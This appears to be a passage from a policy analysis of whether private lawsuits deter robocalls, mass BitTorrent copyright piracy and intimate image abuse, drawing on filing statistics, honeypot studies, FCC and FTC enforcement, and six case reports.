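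The FCC has treated texts as calls for more than twenty years, but a 2025 Supreme Court decision freed judges to disagree with the agency, and the Seventh Circuit has done so. Someone in Chicago who gets a marketing text every day despite being on the do-not-call registry now needs to show that the sender used an autodialer, which she usually can't do after *Duguid*. People elsewhere can still bring the do-not-call claim, unless other courts follow the Seventh Circuit.

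Class actions were already slowing down. Plaintiffs filed 108 in July 2026, down from 198 in July 2025, although the total for the first seven months was still up by almost 10 percent, according to TCPAWorld's *WOAH TCPA CLASS ACTIONS DOWN MASSIVELY IN JULY* (2026). The ruling came halfway through the month, so it can't explain the whole drop. The blog also mentions confusion over the rules for texts and the poor health of one prolific plaintiffs' lawyer, which could matter because so few people are behind these filings.

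The Seventh Circuit's ruling offers a good way to measure deterrence. If private suits have been holding back marketing texts, people on the registry in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin should soon get more of them than people in Ohio or Iowa, where the ruling does not apply. If texts rise equally everywhere, or don't rise at all, the suits probably weren't deterring many of them. National retailers may not bother to treat three states differently, which would hide an effect, but they can sort customers by address when that is profitable.

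### Strike 3 and the settlement business

Strike 3 Holdings, the adult-film company whose subpoenas judges have disagreed about, has filed more than 20,000 copyright suits since 2017 and more than half of all US copyright suits in recent years, according to TorrentFreak's *Strike 3’s Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025*. It filed 4,088 suits in 2025, up from 3,932 the year before.

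Nearly all of its cases are John Doe suits over BitTorrent sharing. Most settle confidentially after the internet provider names the subscriber, typically for a few thousand dollars. Of the cases filed in 2025, 68 percent had closed by the end of the year.

The economics of Strike 3's suits differ greatly from those of an ordinary lawsuit. Filing a federal case costs $405, and the company can use almost the same complaint every time. Suppose each suit costs a total of $600 and settlements average $3,000. Strike 3 breaks even if one defendant in five pays. If half pay, it makes an average of $900 a suit, or about $3.7 million a year on 4,088 suits. The $600 cost and the share who pay are invented, and Strike 3's real profits are not public.

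Settling is usually sensible for a defendant, whether or not he downloaded the films. Strike 3 can allege that someone used his connection to download dozens of films, each worth at least $750 in statutory damages. A lawyer would cost more than the settlement, and if the case continues, his name may end up in a public file next to the films' titles.

In *Copyright Trolling, An Empirical Study* (2015), the law scholar Matthew Sag found that suits naming many John Does at once had become the most common type of copyright case in several federal districts, and that many concerned pornography. Plaintiffs could sue hundreds of strangers for one filing fee, and embarrassment made the defendants willing to pay. Sag argued that mass John Doe litigation is trolling when the plaintiff means it to be a source of income in itself and is not trying to recover a loss or deter infringement. His definition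 is based on conduct, whereas the common definition of a troll, a plaintiff who buys up rights and makes nothing, doesn't fit a film studio.

In a 2018 article, *Defense Against the Dark Arts of Copyright Trolling*, Sag and Jake Haskell estimated that John Doe suits over online infringement made up about half of all copyright cases in the previous three years. They wrote that the typical complaint was boilerplate with weak support, and that plaintiffs set settlement demands just below the cost of a defense.

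Whether Strike 3 is a troll in Sag's sense depends on its motives. It makes and sells its films, so it loses something when people copy them. But critics and judges have called its method a "high-tech shakedown". A company mainly interested in deterrence would also have good reason to publicize its settlements, as the record labels publicized their suits, because a confidential settlement can deter only the person who signs it and anyone he tells.

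### Subscribers who did nothing

In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the owner of the film *The Cobbler* had traced a copy to an internet connection at an adult foster care home. The man who ran the home paid for the service, but residents and visitors could use it too. The Ninth Circuit held that a plaintiff can't proceed against someone merely because he is the registered subscriber, and that the complaint must include something more that points to him.

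Strike 3's filings have set records since *Cobbler Nevada*, despite the obstacle the ruling seems to pose. The ruling applies to a complaint against a named person, and by then the plaintiff has already used a subpoena to learn the name. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., gave this reason for not applying the ruling when it let Strike 3 have its subpoena in 2020. Most defendants settle soon after the company identifies them, so few ask a judge whether the evidence against them is good enough.

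Defendants who do fight sometimes win. Strike 3 sued a retired police officer in Washington State, then dropped its claim after he contested it. He kept the case going to clear his name, and the judge ordered the company to pay about $48,000 of his legal costs. Few people in his position would risk a court fight to avoid a $3,000 payment.

Nobody can say how many innocent subscribers have settled, because the settlements are confidential and nobody tests the evidence.

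### What the yearly records imply about deterrence

Strike 3 has filed more than 20,000 suits, and its filings have grown every year since 2020. It has not run short of people to sue, though one might expect it to if the suits were deterring people from pirating its films.

This suggests that the suits fail to deter piracy, but doesn't prove it. The number of filings depends on how many cases Strike 3 chooses to bring, which can grow while piracy shrinks. If the number of connections sharing its films fell from a million to half a million in a year, there would still be more than enough for 4,088 suits. Individual defendants may well stop after paying $3,000. Some others probably avoid Strike 3's films and download something else, which would help the company without reducing infringement much. Some hide their connections, and TorrentFreak's sponsors include two VPN services.

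The records are stronger evidence against any claim that the suits are solving the problem. A plaintiff who lives on settlements would lose income if everyone obeyed the law. In the worst known case, two lawyers behind a firm called Prenda Law uploaded pornographic films to file-sharing sites, sued people who downloaded them, and went to prison for fraud. Strike 3 has no need to do this because other people already share its films, but its income, like Prenda's, comes from continuing infringement.

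### Where mass suits appear

In robocall suits, individuals sue companies, while in Strike 3's file-sharing suits, a company sues individuals. In both, each case is cheap to prepare and the statute sets an award far above the plaintiff's loss. The defendant can also afford a settlement and has a good reason to pay one. A lender settles because a class action could cost it millions, and a Strike 3 defendant settles because he doesn't want his family to read the complaint.

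The amount of harm seems to matter much less to who gets sued. A caller who empties a retiree's savings account from abroad does far more damage than a shop that texts a customer at 9:15 p.m., but the shop gets the lawyer's letter. One studio's adult films must be only a small part of what people share on BitTorrent, but they account for more than half of the copyright suits. The music industry, which once said that file sharing threatened its survival, stopped filing mass suits long ago.

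The economics predicts this pattern. A bank or national retailer faces a high enough risk of being sued to justify paying for compliance staff, while an overseas scammer faces almost none.

Strike 3's newest target, Facebook's owner Meta, also fits the pattern. In July 2025 Strike 3 sued Meta for up to $359 million, alleging that the company had used BitTorrent to copy 2,396 of Strike 3's films to train AI models. A full award would equal about 120,000 settlements of $3,000. Meta denies the allegation and offers an explanation familiar to many subscribers, that employees, contractors or visitors may have downloaded the films on its network for personal use.

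## Measurements of robocall volume and of enforcement against carriers

Court records show how many robocall suits people file, but it would also help to know how many illegal calls there are when judging whether the suits deter anyone. Nobody has a direct count, because a phone company's records show that a call took place but not whether the recipient had agreed to receive it. Published figures rely on samples and complaints, which don't always rise and fall together.

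### Three ways to count robocalls

Most news stories about robocall volume use estimates from YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app. According to YouMail's *Put Robocallers Out of Business*, the company extrapolates from the tens of millions of calls its users receive each month. If it saw 40 million robocalls in a month and estimated 4 billion nationally, each call it saw would represent about 100. YouMail identifies robocalls using recordings, calling patterns and consumer feedback. People who install a blocking app may well get more unwanted calls than their neighbors, and outsiders can't check how the company corrects for that.

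YouMail's total also includes lawful robocalls, such as school closure notices and prescription reminders. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49 percent of the total in July 2026. That share is only a rough guide to illegal calls, because it includes some lawful telemarketing that customers agreed to in writing and omits some payment reminders that are unlawful because they go to the wrong person.

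Researchers often measure robocall volume with a honeypot, a bank of idle phone numbers that record incoming calls. Nobody has given these numbers to a pharmacy or a store, so nearly all the calls are unsolicited, apart from misdials and calls meant for a number's previous owner. But a honeypot misses callers who work from lists of real customers. It can also fail to reveal what a call is about. In one recording, a voice asked for the business owner, and the call ended after six seconds of silence. A similar call continued when it reached a honeypot that played replies.

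The third source is complaints to the Do Not Call Registry. These come from real people, but most people who get an illegal call never complain, and those who do may be mistaken about whether it was illegal. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) gives the registry's recent complaint totals and the share that concerned robocalls, which can be compared with YouMail's estimates.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
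|---|---|---|---|
| All robocalls (YouMail) | 55.0 billion | 52.8 billion | 52.5 billion |
| Do Not Call complaints | 2.12 million | 2.09 million | 2.6 million |
| Complaints about robocalls | 1.16 million | 1.10 million | 1.59 million |

The number of robocalls barely changed in 2025, but complaints about them rose 44 percent. A change in the mix of calls may explain much of the difference. Altwlkany and colleagues report that scam and telemarketing calls rose 15.6 percent that year, so lawful calls must have fallen. They also cite the consumer group U.S. PIRG, which put the 2025 average at 2.56 billion robocalls a month, the highest since 2019. YouMail's total averages almost 4.4 billion a month, so PIRG evidently leaves out reminders and similar calls.

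### The trend since 2017, and why it says little about lawsuits

YouMail's annual estimate of robocalls rose from 30.5 billion in 2017 to 58.5 billion in 2019, then fell to 45.8 billion in 2020, according to NCLC's *Scam Robocalls Appendix 1* (2022). Since 2021 it has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

Monthly volume varies more. It peaked in April 2025 and was 24 percent lower by October, at just under 3.8 billion, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). By July 2026 it had risen to 4.35 billion, the highest in a year and more than 15 percent above the October low. The total for the 12 months through July was 48.7 billion, the lowest since September 2022, partly because it no longer included the April 2025 peak. Scam calls rose faster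 than other robocalls, by 24 percent in June and 14 percent in July, and reached 27 percent of all robocalls, according to TransNexus' *Robocall trends in July 2026* (2026).

Private suits rose by half or more in 2025, and total robocalls fell by 1 percent. Neither that small decline nor the steep fall in robocalls between April and October shows whether the suits worked.

Events unrelated to lawsuits can change robocall volume substantially. It fell by more than a fifth in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In February 2021 it returned to its pre-pandemic level, at 4.6 billion calls (Morris, *Robocalls spike to pre-pandemic levels*, 2021). In October 2024 it rose 9.5 percent from the previous month, which YouMail attributed to the approaching elections (Telecompetitor, *Robocall Research Sees Decline for 2024, Despite October Increase*, 2024).

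The effect of the suits could easily be too small to see against swings like these. If the businesses that worry about lawsuits made a fifth of all robocalls, and the threat of a suit led them to make 10 percent fewer, the total would fall by 2 percent. The suits would have deterred those businesses, but the drop would not be visible in YouMail's monthly figures. Cause can also run the other way, since more illegal calls give plaintiffs more to sue over.

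A comparison over a longer period doesn't settle whether private suits deter robocalls either. Filings fell by more than half between 2017 and 2023 while the number of robocalls rose by 80 percent, which might suggest that the suits had been deterring callers. But there were fewer calls in 2023 than in 2019, even though the Supreme Court had made suits harder to bring between those years.

### Five years of calls to idle numbers

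*Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) compared unsolicited calls to two honeypots, which are sets of phone numbers set up to receive such calls, with consumer complaints and evidence from federal investigations. The Robocall Observatory, North Carolina State University's honeypot, received 10 million calls between April 2019 and May 2024. RRAPTOR, a commercial system that plays prompts to keep callers talking, received 949,000 calls in the first five months of 2024.

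The Observatory answered and recorded 2.3 million of its calls, but only about a quarter of the recordings contained enough speech to analyze. Software converted each of those into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar-sounding recordings had similar lists, and grouped the recordings whose lists nearly matched. This sorted 360,723 calls into 43,822 campaigns, the researchers' term for sets of calls that play the same message.

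The researchers found a slow decline in calls over the five years, of between 25 and 50 percent. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, based on only 11 months of data, had found a steady rate. The paper's totals work out to about 7,200 calls a day before November 2021 and 3,450 a day afterward, a drop at the top of that range. The decline was uneven, and a straight trend line accounts for only 23 percent of the month-to-month variation.

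YouMail's total fell by only 6 percent between 2019 and 2023. The gap between this and the drop in calls to idle numbers may reflect the lawful calls in YouMail's figures, which idle numbers rarely get. Callers may also have switched from dialing at random to buying lists of people who are likely to answer, which would reduce calls to idle numbers but not to real people. Do Not Call complaints were almost flat over the study period, and reported fraud losses rose from 2022 to 2023.

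Prasad and colleagues could not attribute the decline to any single factor. During those years Congress strengthened the robocall laws, carriers began to authenticate caller ID, and regulators started to pursue the companies that let illegal calls into the country. Private suits were probably not the main cause, because fewer people were filing them at the end of the period than at the beginning.

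The data also show that a victim can learn little from the number on her screen. Over 143 days, the Observatory's 344,000 calls came from 152,000 different numbers, an average of about 2.3 calls per number. To sue over repeated sales calls, a victim has to show that the same business called her more than once, but its calls will often come from different numbers.

### Signed calls

The caller-ID authentication system STIR/SHAKEN was supposed to make phone numbers more trustworthy. Large carriers had to adopt it for internet-based calls by June 30, 2021. The carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature with one of three levels of trust. Full attestation means the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. Partial attestation means it knows the customer but can't confirm that right. Gateway attestation means only that the call entered the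 network there, for example from abroad. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and uses the level to decide whether to complete the call, label it as likely spam, or block it.

Robocallers adapted to call signing. The share of calls reaching the Observatory with a signature rose from about 60 percent in November 2021 to about 80 percent in May 2024. Full attestation, the highest level of trust, was the most common level at both honeypots. It covered 51 percent of the Observatory's calls in 2024, while the Congressional Research Service puts the figure for all U.S. call traffic in early 2026 at about 45 percent. The dates differ, but unsolicited calls appear to be about as likely as other calls to get full attestation.

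Callers can do this because a signature covers only the number, not the message. A robocaller can rent a genuine number from a carrier and call from it without spoofing. Altwlkany and colleagues judge that STIR/SHAKEN has not been effective, partly because it can't fully authenticate calls that start abroad or cross older, non-internet parts of the network. The Congressional Research Service reports that STIR/SHAKEN has been credited with an 11 percent decline in spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but finds its effect on the total number of robocalls hard to pinpoint.

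Some of the traffic may have moved to text messages, which have no equivalent signature. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. The increase could be displacement, as when file sharers moved to networks the record companies weren't watching, or ordinary growth in lawful business texting.

In principle, signatures should help plaintiffs. A fully attested call has a carrier behind it that claims to know the customer, so a subpoena to that carrier ought to produce a name. It may be the name of a shell company. The FCC asked for comments in April 2026 on what information carriers must collect from customers before letting them make calls. On November 19, 2026, it also voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, partly to prevent scam calls and partly over espionage, according to Phillips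 (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

### Following a call back through the carriers

A call may cross many networks before it reaches the recipient, and each carrier's records identify only the carrier that passed it the call. Finding the source means asking each carrier in turn, a process called traceback. The Industry Traceback Group, which the trade association USTelecom set up in 2015, coordinates tracebacks nationwide.

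The group starts with a suspicious call, which may be reported by a consumer, a carrier or the police. It contacts the carrier that delivered the call, and that carrier names the one that passed it the call on a shared website. The group repeats this until it reaches the originating carrier or a dead end. The originating carrier must then investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, if necessary by closing the account. Every carrier must answer a traceback request within 24 hours.

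Speed is a large part of the group's advantage over a private suit. If a call crossed five carriers and each took the full day to respond, the group would trace it within a week. A plaintiff who had to subpoena each carrier in turn and wait a month for each reply would need five months. However, the group completes only a few hundred tracebacks a month, compared with billions of calls.

The FCC keeps a Robocall Mitigation Database of providers that have certified their efforts to prevent illegal calls, and other carriers must refuse traffic from any provider it removes. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that on November 13, 2026, the FCC cut off eight providers that had ignored traceback requests and gave other carriers two days to stop accepting their calls. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith,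 2026) reports that the FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025.

Pressure on carriers can reach callers that a private suit can't. A fraudulent call center overseas may have no assets in the United States and no known owner, but it needs a carrier that connects to the American network to call an American phone. Regulators can stop the calls without identifying the caller or collecting any money if the threat of removal from the network makes the carrier drop that customer rather than lose its whole business. This is the argument for gatekeeper liability, with removal in place of damages.

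The owners of a carrier that exists only to bring in illegal traffic have less to fear, since they can set up another one. National robocall totals don't show a lasting effect either. The FCC removed most of the 1,400 companies in August 2025, and robocall volume was lower that October. But it had been falling since the spring, and it has risen since October even though the removals have continued.

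### Project Point of No Entry

The best evidence on whether pressure on carriers works concerns the Federal Trade Commission's Project Point of No Entry. The FTC writes to gateway providers, the companies through which foreign calls enter the American network, and demands that they stop carrying illegal traffic. Prasad and colleagues searched their honeypots for the messages in the recordings attached to 31 of these letters, 1,353 tracebacks in all.

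About 99 percent of the campaigns named in the letters stopped. These campaigns had made up 5.5 percent of the calls that the researchers could sort into campaigns, a large share for 31 letters. In 2024 they made up only 0.5 percent of such calls at the Observatory and 1.4 percent at RRAPTOR.

The decline in the Observatory's share, from 5.5 to 0.5 percent, is large, but the study has no comparison group, and many campaigns end on their own. More than half of the 6,010 callback numbers given in the Observatory's recorded messages lasted less than a day. Measuring the letters' effect would require knowing how many similar campaigns that nobody targeted were still running in 2024. But the targeted campaigns had typically been running for a long time, so it is unlikely that nearly all of them would have ended by chance.

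The researchers define a campaign by its recorded message, so a caller who replaces a fake Amazon message with one about a bank counts as having stopped, even if the number of calls stays the same. The 99 percent figure is therefore the share of messages that stopped, and the share of callers who gave up could be much lower.

The campaigns that survived often used several carriers. One that threatened to cut off the listener's electricity within 30 minutes used 10, and another about an iPhone supposedly ordered on the listener's Amazon account used five. The average was 1.62 carriers, so one or two letters to carriers could have disconnected most callers.

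The letters also came late. On average, the Observatory received its first call from a targeted campaign 387 days before the first call that investigators traced, and the letter came after the traceback. Suppose a campaign costs $5,000 to set up and earns $1,000 a month. A caller who expects to run it for a year or more and never be fined will make money, and has good reason to start again with a new recording. Faster tracebacks would do more to deter that caller than heavier penalties would.

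When a carrier disconnects a customer, the calls stop even if the customer isn't deterred. A letter might deter carriers rather than callers, because carriers have a continuing business to protect, and a carrier that reads about another's removal may start to check its own customers. The honeypot data don't show whether that happened.

### The agencies' own figures

Federal agencies report similar successes, on weaker evidence. In July 2022 the FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying calls from a network that had made huge numbers of recorded calls across the country offering to extend car warranties. It later said that such calls had fallen by 99 percent, citing data from the call-blocking company RoboKiller. In April 2023 the FTC said that nearly all of the 24 companies that received its first Point of No Entry letters had reduced or stopped the illegal traffic.

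The warranty calls probably did collapse, since so large a fall so soon after the order is hard to explain otherwise. But the agency counted calls for only one sales pitch. YouMail's total for all robocalls was about 50 billion in both 2021 and 2022, and rose to 55 billion in 2023. Other calls evidently replaced the warranty calls, whether or not the same people made them. The FTC's figure has a similar weakness, because a foreign call center that loses one gateway can look for another, and its calls then appear in another company's traffic. Both agencies were also reporting on their own work.

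The warranty case is also discouraging evidence about specific deterrence. The two men the FCC held chiefly responsible were already under lifetime telemarketing bans after earlier suits by the FTC and the state of Texas. Those bans had not kept them from placing billions of calls, but an order to the phone companies did.

### Federal fines that go unpaid

In August 2023 the FCC fined the same network almost $300 million, a record for the agency. By the end of 2023, the government had collected none of the robocall penalties imposed that year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FCC can't sue to collect its fines and has to refer them to the Justice Department. The department actively pursued two of the nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. Often it can't find the caller, or it gives other cases priority.

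In 2024 the department won a $9.9 million penalty against an Idaho man for thousands of spoofed calls, and the unpaid $10 million order against the company behind billions of robocalls.

The federal government has investigators and subpoena power and doesn't need its cases to make a profit, but like private plaintiffs it rarely gets money from illegal callers. Prasad and colleagues put the civil penalty under the FTC's telemarketing rules at more than $50,000 per violation, over 100 times the basic $500 that a private plaintiff can win. They say the rules have done little to prevent mass illegal calling because it is so profitable that far more call centers break the law than the authorities can pursue. If a $50,000 penalty doesn't deter these callers, a larger private award is unlikely to.

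Penalties against carriers are easier to collect. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted spoofed robocalls that used a cloned voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly. Like the banks and retailers that private plaintiffs sue, a carrier with a real business can pay a fine and wants to keep operating.

The Senate version of the proposed Foreign Robocall Elimination Act would require providers to post a $100,000 bond before carrying calls, and the House version would let the FCC require a bond of up to that amount. Supporters expect the insurers behind the bonds to vet providers, because the bonds could be used to compensate consumers. At $500 a call, $100,000 would cover only 200 illegal calls, and a small honest provider might struggle to pay for the bond.

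## Case reports of lawsuits over intimate images

Regulators can stop some robocalls without finding the caller by threatening the carriers that every call must pass through. A victim of intimate image abuse usually has to sue the person who posted the picture, because Section 230 protects the website. Few victims do, and no published study appears to measure whether their suits deter others from sharing such images. The evidence comes from individual cases and some indirect research on state criminal laws.

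### Few suits and little measurement

There seems to be no public count of suits under section 6851, the federal claim that took effect in October 2022. Counsel Stack's online edition of the U.S. Code lists 15 related court opinions: two from 2023, four from 2024 and nine from 2025. The list is a selection, and many suits end before a judge writes an opinion, so it undercounts suits. But even 100 suits for every listed opinion would total only 1,500 in three years, while Strike 3 alone filed 4,088 copyright suits in 2025.

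State criminal laws should be easier to study, because states passed them at different times. New Jersey passed the first in 2004 (Bayles, *With Online Revenge Porn, The Law Is Still Catching Up*, 2020). By April 2023, 48 states had one, but only 12 let victims sue (Eghbal, *The Price of Inaction*, 2025). However, nobody seems to have published a comparison of sharing in states with and without such laws. The closest study, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), examines a federal criminal law and the closure of a large deepfake site. These may have moved the sharing of deepfakes more than they reduced it.

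*Revenge Porn* (2022), an analysis of state statutes, found many of them vague and inconsistent with how people commit the offense, and called the social science research scant. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Legislation Combating Digital Non-consensual Sexually Explicit Image Distribution* (2022) analyzed court cases in light of research suggesting that the laws had not helped victims much. Neither analyzing statutes nor analyzing court cases can show whether people were deterred.

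Surveys of victims don't show whether lawsuits deter misuse either. In a 2016 phone survey, 4 percent of Americans said they had been victims, and in Eaton and colleagues' 2017 online survey the figure was 8 percent, according to Magaldi, Sales and Paul (2020), in *Revenge Porn*. The increase doesn't show that the criminal laws many states passed in the 2010s failed, because the second survey recruited people through Facebook advertisements, which could easily account for the difference.

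A good study might find little effect because the authorities seldom enforce these laws. According to Bayles, 17 states treated the offense only as a misdemeanor in 2020, and local police gave it low priority.

### Six lawsuits

In *S.S. v. Collins*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, a man sued a woman with whom he had a brief long-distance relationship in 2015. He alleged that in 2022 she sent intimate images and videos of him to his family and girlfriend in more than 77 anonymous text messages over three weeks. He knew whom to sue because he had sent the images to nobody else and, he said, she had admitted it. A sheriff served her nine months after he filed. She never responded, and the judge entered a default judgment but left the amount of damages to a later hearing. He sought at least $150,000 for each of the 14 images and videos, or $2.1 million.

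In *Doe v. Constant*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, the plaintiff also had one suspect from the outset. She testified that only the defendant could have taken the photographs, but they had been distributed under invented names, so she had to prove that he was responsible. Her private investigator triggered a login check that tied one of the false accounts to the defendant's phone number. He also emailed the false identities a tracking link, which led back to the network of the defendant's former employer. The defendant came to the hearing without a lawyer, denied everything and offered no evidence. In July 2024 the judge issued a preliminary injunction forbidding him to disclose the images while the case continues.

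In *Doe v. Williams*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, the plaintiff alleges that one defendant recorded an intimate video of her and sent it to another, who passed it on. She also sued 30 people she could not name, as John and Jane Does. Both named defendants contested the suit. The man accused of passing the video on argued that Section 230 protects websites and also users who forward other people's material. The judge doubted this but did not rule it out, and let the case go ahead. He had found only one earlier section 6851 case that decided the question, and that court rejected the argument. If other judges accepted it, many people who repost images would be protected from the federal claim.

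In *Conradis et al v. Geiger et al* (2021), which Holcomb discusses, two sisters had more trouble finding their defendant. A man with several Facebook accounts had demanded more pictures from one sister and urged other people to blackmail her. The sisters sued him as a John Doe in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in 2018, got his details from internet providers, and named him in April 2020. Several attempts to hand him the papers failed, so the judge allowed another method of delivery. The day before his answer was due, he filed for bankruptcy, which automatically stopped the suit. The bankruptcy court let the sisters seek an injunction but not damages for what he had already done. He never answered, and in September 2021 the judge permanently barred him from using the images.

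Holcomb had thought that Florida's statute would not cover this man, because it requires an intent to cause distress. The judge ruled that it did, citing posts in which the man said he wanted to harm the sisters. But nobody had argued his side, and a defendant who appeared in court might have done better.

The two largest awards were against former partners. In 2018 a federal judge in California entered a $6.45 million default judgment against David Elam, including $450,000 for copyright infringement. Bayles explains that victims own the copyright in pictures they took themselves, and that lawyers use copyright claims because they are one of the few exceptions to Section 230. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded a woman known as D.L. $1.2 billion against a former partner who had posted her images and sent them to her family and coworkers. According to Eghbal, $200 million was for mental anguish and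 $1 billion to punish him. The defendant did not appear at the trial, and D.L.'s lawyer acknowledged that she was unlikely to collect.

| Suit | Suspect known at the start? | How the plaintiff identified the defendant | Defendant's response | Result | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S.S. v. Collins* | Yes | Only she had the images | None | Default judgment, amount undecided | None reported |
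| *Doe v. Constant* | Yes | Private investigator | Appeared without a lawyer | Preliminary injunction | None awarded at that stage |
| *Doe v. Williams* | Two yes, 30 no | Knew both personally | Both contested the case | Judge refused to dismiss it | None awarded at that stage |
| *Conradis v. Geiger* | No | Internet providers' records | Bankruptcy, then none | Permanent injunction | None from him; another defendant settled |
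| Elam (California) | Yes | Former partner | None | $6.45 million | Unknown |
| D.L. (Texas) | Yes | Former partner | Absent from the trial | $1.2 billion | Unlikely, according to her lawyer |

### Who gets sued

Five of the six suits began with a suspect the plaintiff already knew. The pattern also holds outside this small group. None of the 15 opinions that Counsel Stack lists has a title naming only an unknown defendant. In one of them, *Aaron v. Ferrell* in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, the plaintiff accused a woman involved in a dispute over a relationship of sharing a video, which she denied. In October 2026 a woman sued a lawyer she had lived with, alleging that he secretly photographed her and sent the picture to three friends, according to Lee (2026) in *Doe Dockets*.

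This could reflect who commits the offense. Eghbal cites a study in which 86 percent of offenders had a personal relationship with the victim. If that figure is right, and victims sued strangers just as readily as people they knew, at least five of six suits would involve a known person about 80 percent of the time (0.86^6 + 6 × 0.86^5 × 0.14 ≈ 0.80). So six cases can't show that anonymity protects the first person to post an image. The 86 percent figure is probably too high, though, because a victim who never learns who posted her picture can't say whether she knew him.

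Published opinions also leave out many failed attempts, because a victim whose subpoena produces nothing may drop the case before a judge writes anything of substance. Daniel Szalkiewicz, a New York lawyer who represented the plaintiff in *S.S. v. Collins* and has sued email addresses and usernames on behalf of other clients, told Bayles that "very rarely do you know who the individual is". That seems to contradict the cases, but some of the difference may be between suspecting someone and having proof, since many victims have a suspect but lack the evidence. One of his clients, Spring Chenoa Cooper, was sure that her former boyfriend had posted her pictures, because only he had them, but Szalkiewicz still subpoenaed Tumblr, Google and several internet providers to prove it.

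A false name protects a vengeful former partner less than he may think, because the victim starts with a very short list of people who had the picture. He is easier to find than a BitTorrent user, whom a plaintiff can trace only through an IP address, so he should expect a higher risk. How much higher depends on whether the victim can afford an investigator.

The evidence that lawsuits miss people who repost images is stronger. In *Doe v. Williams*, 30 defendants were still unnamed when the judge ruled. The man in the Florida case had encouraged others to spread the pictures, but the sisters' suit ended with one settlement and one injunction. The October 2026 complaint gives only the initials of the three friends who received the picture. A stranger who reposts an image can also say more plausibly than the leaker that he did not know the woman had not consented.

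Strangers who misuse intimate images sometimes get caught, mostly by the police. Men who hacked celebrities' accounts and stole their pictures in 2014 received sentences of eight to 34 months, according to Eghbal. Magaldi and colleagues describe the man who filmed the sports reporter Erin Andrews through a hotel peephole in 2008. A jury awarded Andrews $55 million in 2016 and held the hotel's owner and operator responsible for 49 percent of it. Unlike her stalker, the owner and operator had money, but most victims of online posting have no such business to sue.

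### Defaults and unpaid awards

Four of the six defendants or groups of defendants never defended themselves at trial. When a defendant defaults, the judge accepts the plaintiff's account of the facts, except for the amount of damages. Someone with savings and a job would normally hire a lawyer to avoid that, so a default often suggests the defendant has little to lose or hopes nobody will collect the damages.

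The $1.2 billion Texas award is 8,000 times the $150,000 available under the federal statute, though few individuals could pay either. D.L.'s lawyer said that anyone who set out to ruin a person emotionally would face a judgment that would ruin him financially for life. That may be true of a defendant with a steady income, since a creditor can often take part of his wages for years. Counting future wages in the worked example of an anonymous poster would raise the most he could lose above $10,000, but nowhere near $1.2 billion.

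Bankruptcy reduces the threat further. American bankruptcy law does not let people escape debts for willful and malicious injury, but a victim generally has to prove in bankruptcy court that this exception applies, which means more litigation against someone who may have nothing. The sisters in Florida ultimately asked for no money.

Suing can also cost the victim more than it costs the defendant. Katie Hill resigned from Congress after intimate pictures of her appeared in the press, and sued her former husband and two news outlets. A judge used a law that protects speech from abusive suits to dismiss her claims and ordered her to pay about $220,000 in legal fees, according to Eghbal. She later filed for bankruptcy. Her case was unusual because the public has more interest in a politician's conduct than in a private person's, but a lawyer would still have to warn any victim about it if she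 wanted to sue a newspaper.

### A cheaper tribunal in Canada

British Columbia has removed much of the cost of suing. Its Intimate Images Protection Act, in effect since January 2024, lets victims bring claims online to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which also handles small claims. The act covers altered images, including deepfakes. The tribunal can order the person responsible, internet platforms and search engines to take an image down, according to Kyla Lee's *Sharing Someone's Intimate Images in B.C. Now Costs Up to $75,000* (2026). American courts can rarely order a platform to do this.

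In 2026 the tribunal ordered a man in Kamloops to pay a former partner $50,000. He said he had only sent her pictures to other users of a forum in private messages, but at least twelve ended up online, and one post drew more than 30,000 views. *B.C. woman fights for $50K in intimate image case against her ex* (Ali, 2026) covers what appears to be the same case and reports that the man admitted sharing the pictures but said he had not meant them to go online. The tribunal held him responsible anyway. This is a partial solution when the strangers who spread an image can't be reached, because the first person to share it pays for what the others do with it.

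The tribunal has also ordered a man to pay $20,000 for repeatedly posting videos he had taken of a "near stranger" (Steacy, 2026, *Man ordered to pay $20K in damages for sharing woman's intimate images*). Cheaper procedures may therefore widen the range of people who get sued, though a man who films someone in person is easier to find than someone who copies a file.

On March 18, 2026, the province raised the maximum award from $5,000 to $75,000. Someone with $10,000 in reachable assets could previously lose at most half of them and can now lose them all, so the change could deter even people with little money. Researchers have an unusually good chance to test whether the size of an award matters by comparing the province with one that did not change its awards, provided that they measure sharing and not just claims.

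### Citron's civil right and the case against it

Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Fight for Privacy* (2022) that American law should recognize a civil right to intimate privacy, meaning people's control over who has access to their bodies, sexual lives, health and close relationships. Nobody could then trade that privacy away for profit or convenience without a good reason. A company that held intimate data would have to act as its guardian, collect only what its service strictly needs, delete it afterward and never sell it.

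Citron does not expect much from suits against the people who post intimate images. She told the journalist Julia Angwin that most of them have too little money to be worth suing, and that most lawyers can't work for free. She therefore directs much of her proposal at websites and platforms. She says that 9,500 sites are dedicated to intimate image abuse. Under her proposal, sites that deliberately solicit or keep up such images would lose their Section 230 protection, and other platforms would have to take specified steps against abuse to keep theirs. As a smaller reform, Congress could let victims sue a platform for an order to remove the image and make the platform pay their legal fees.

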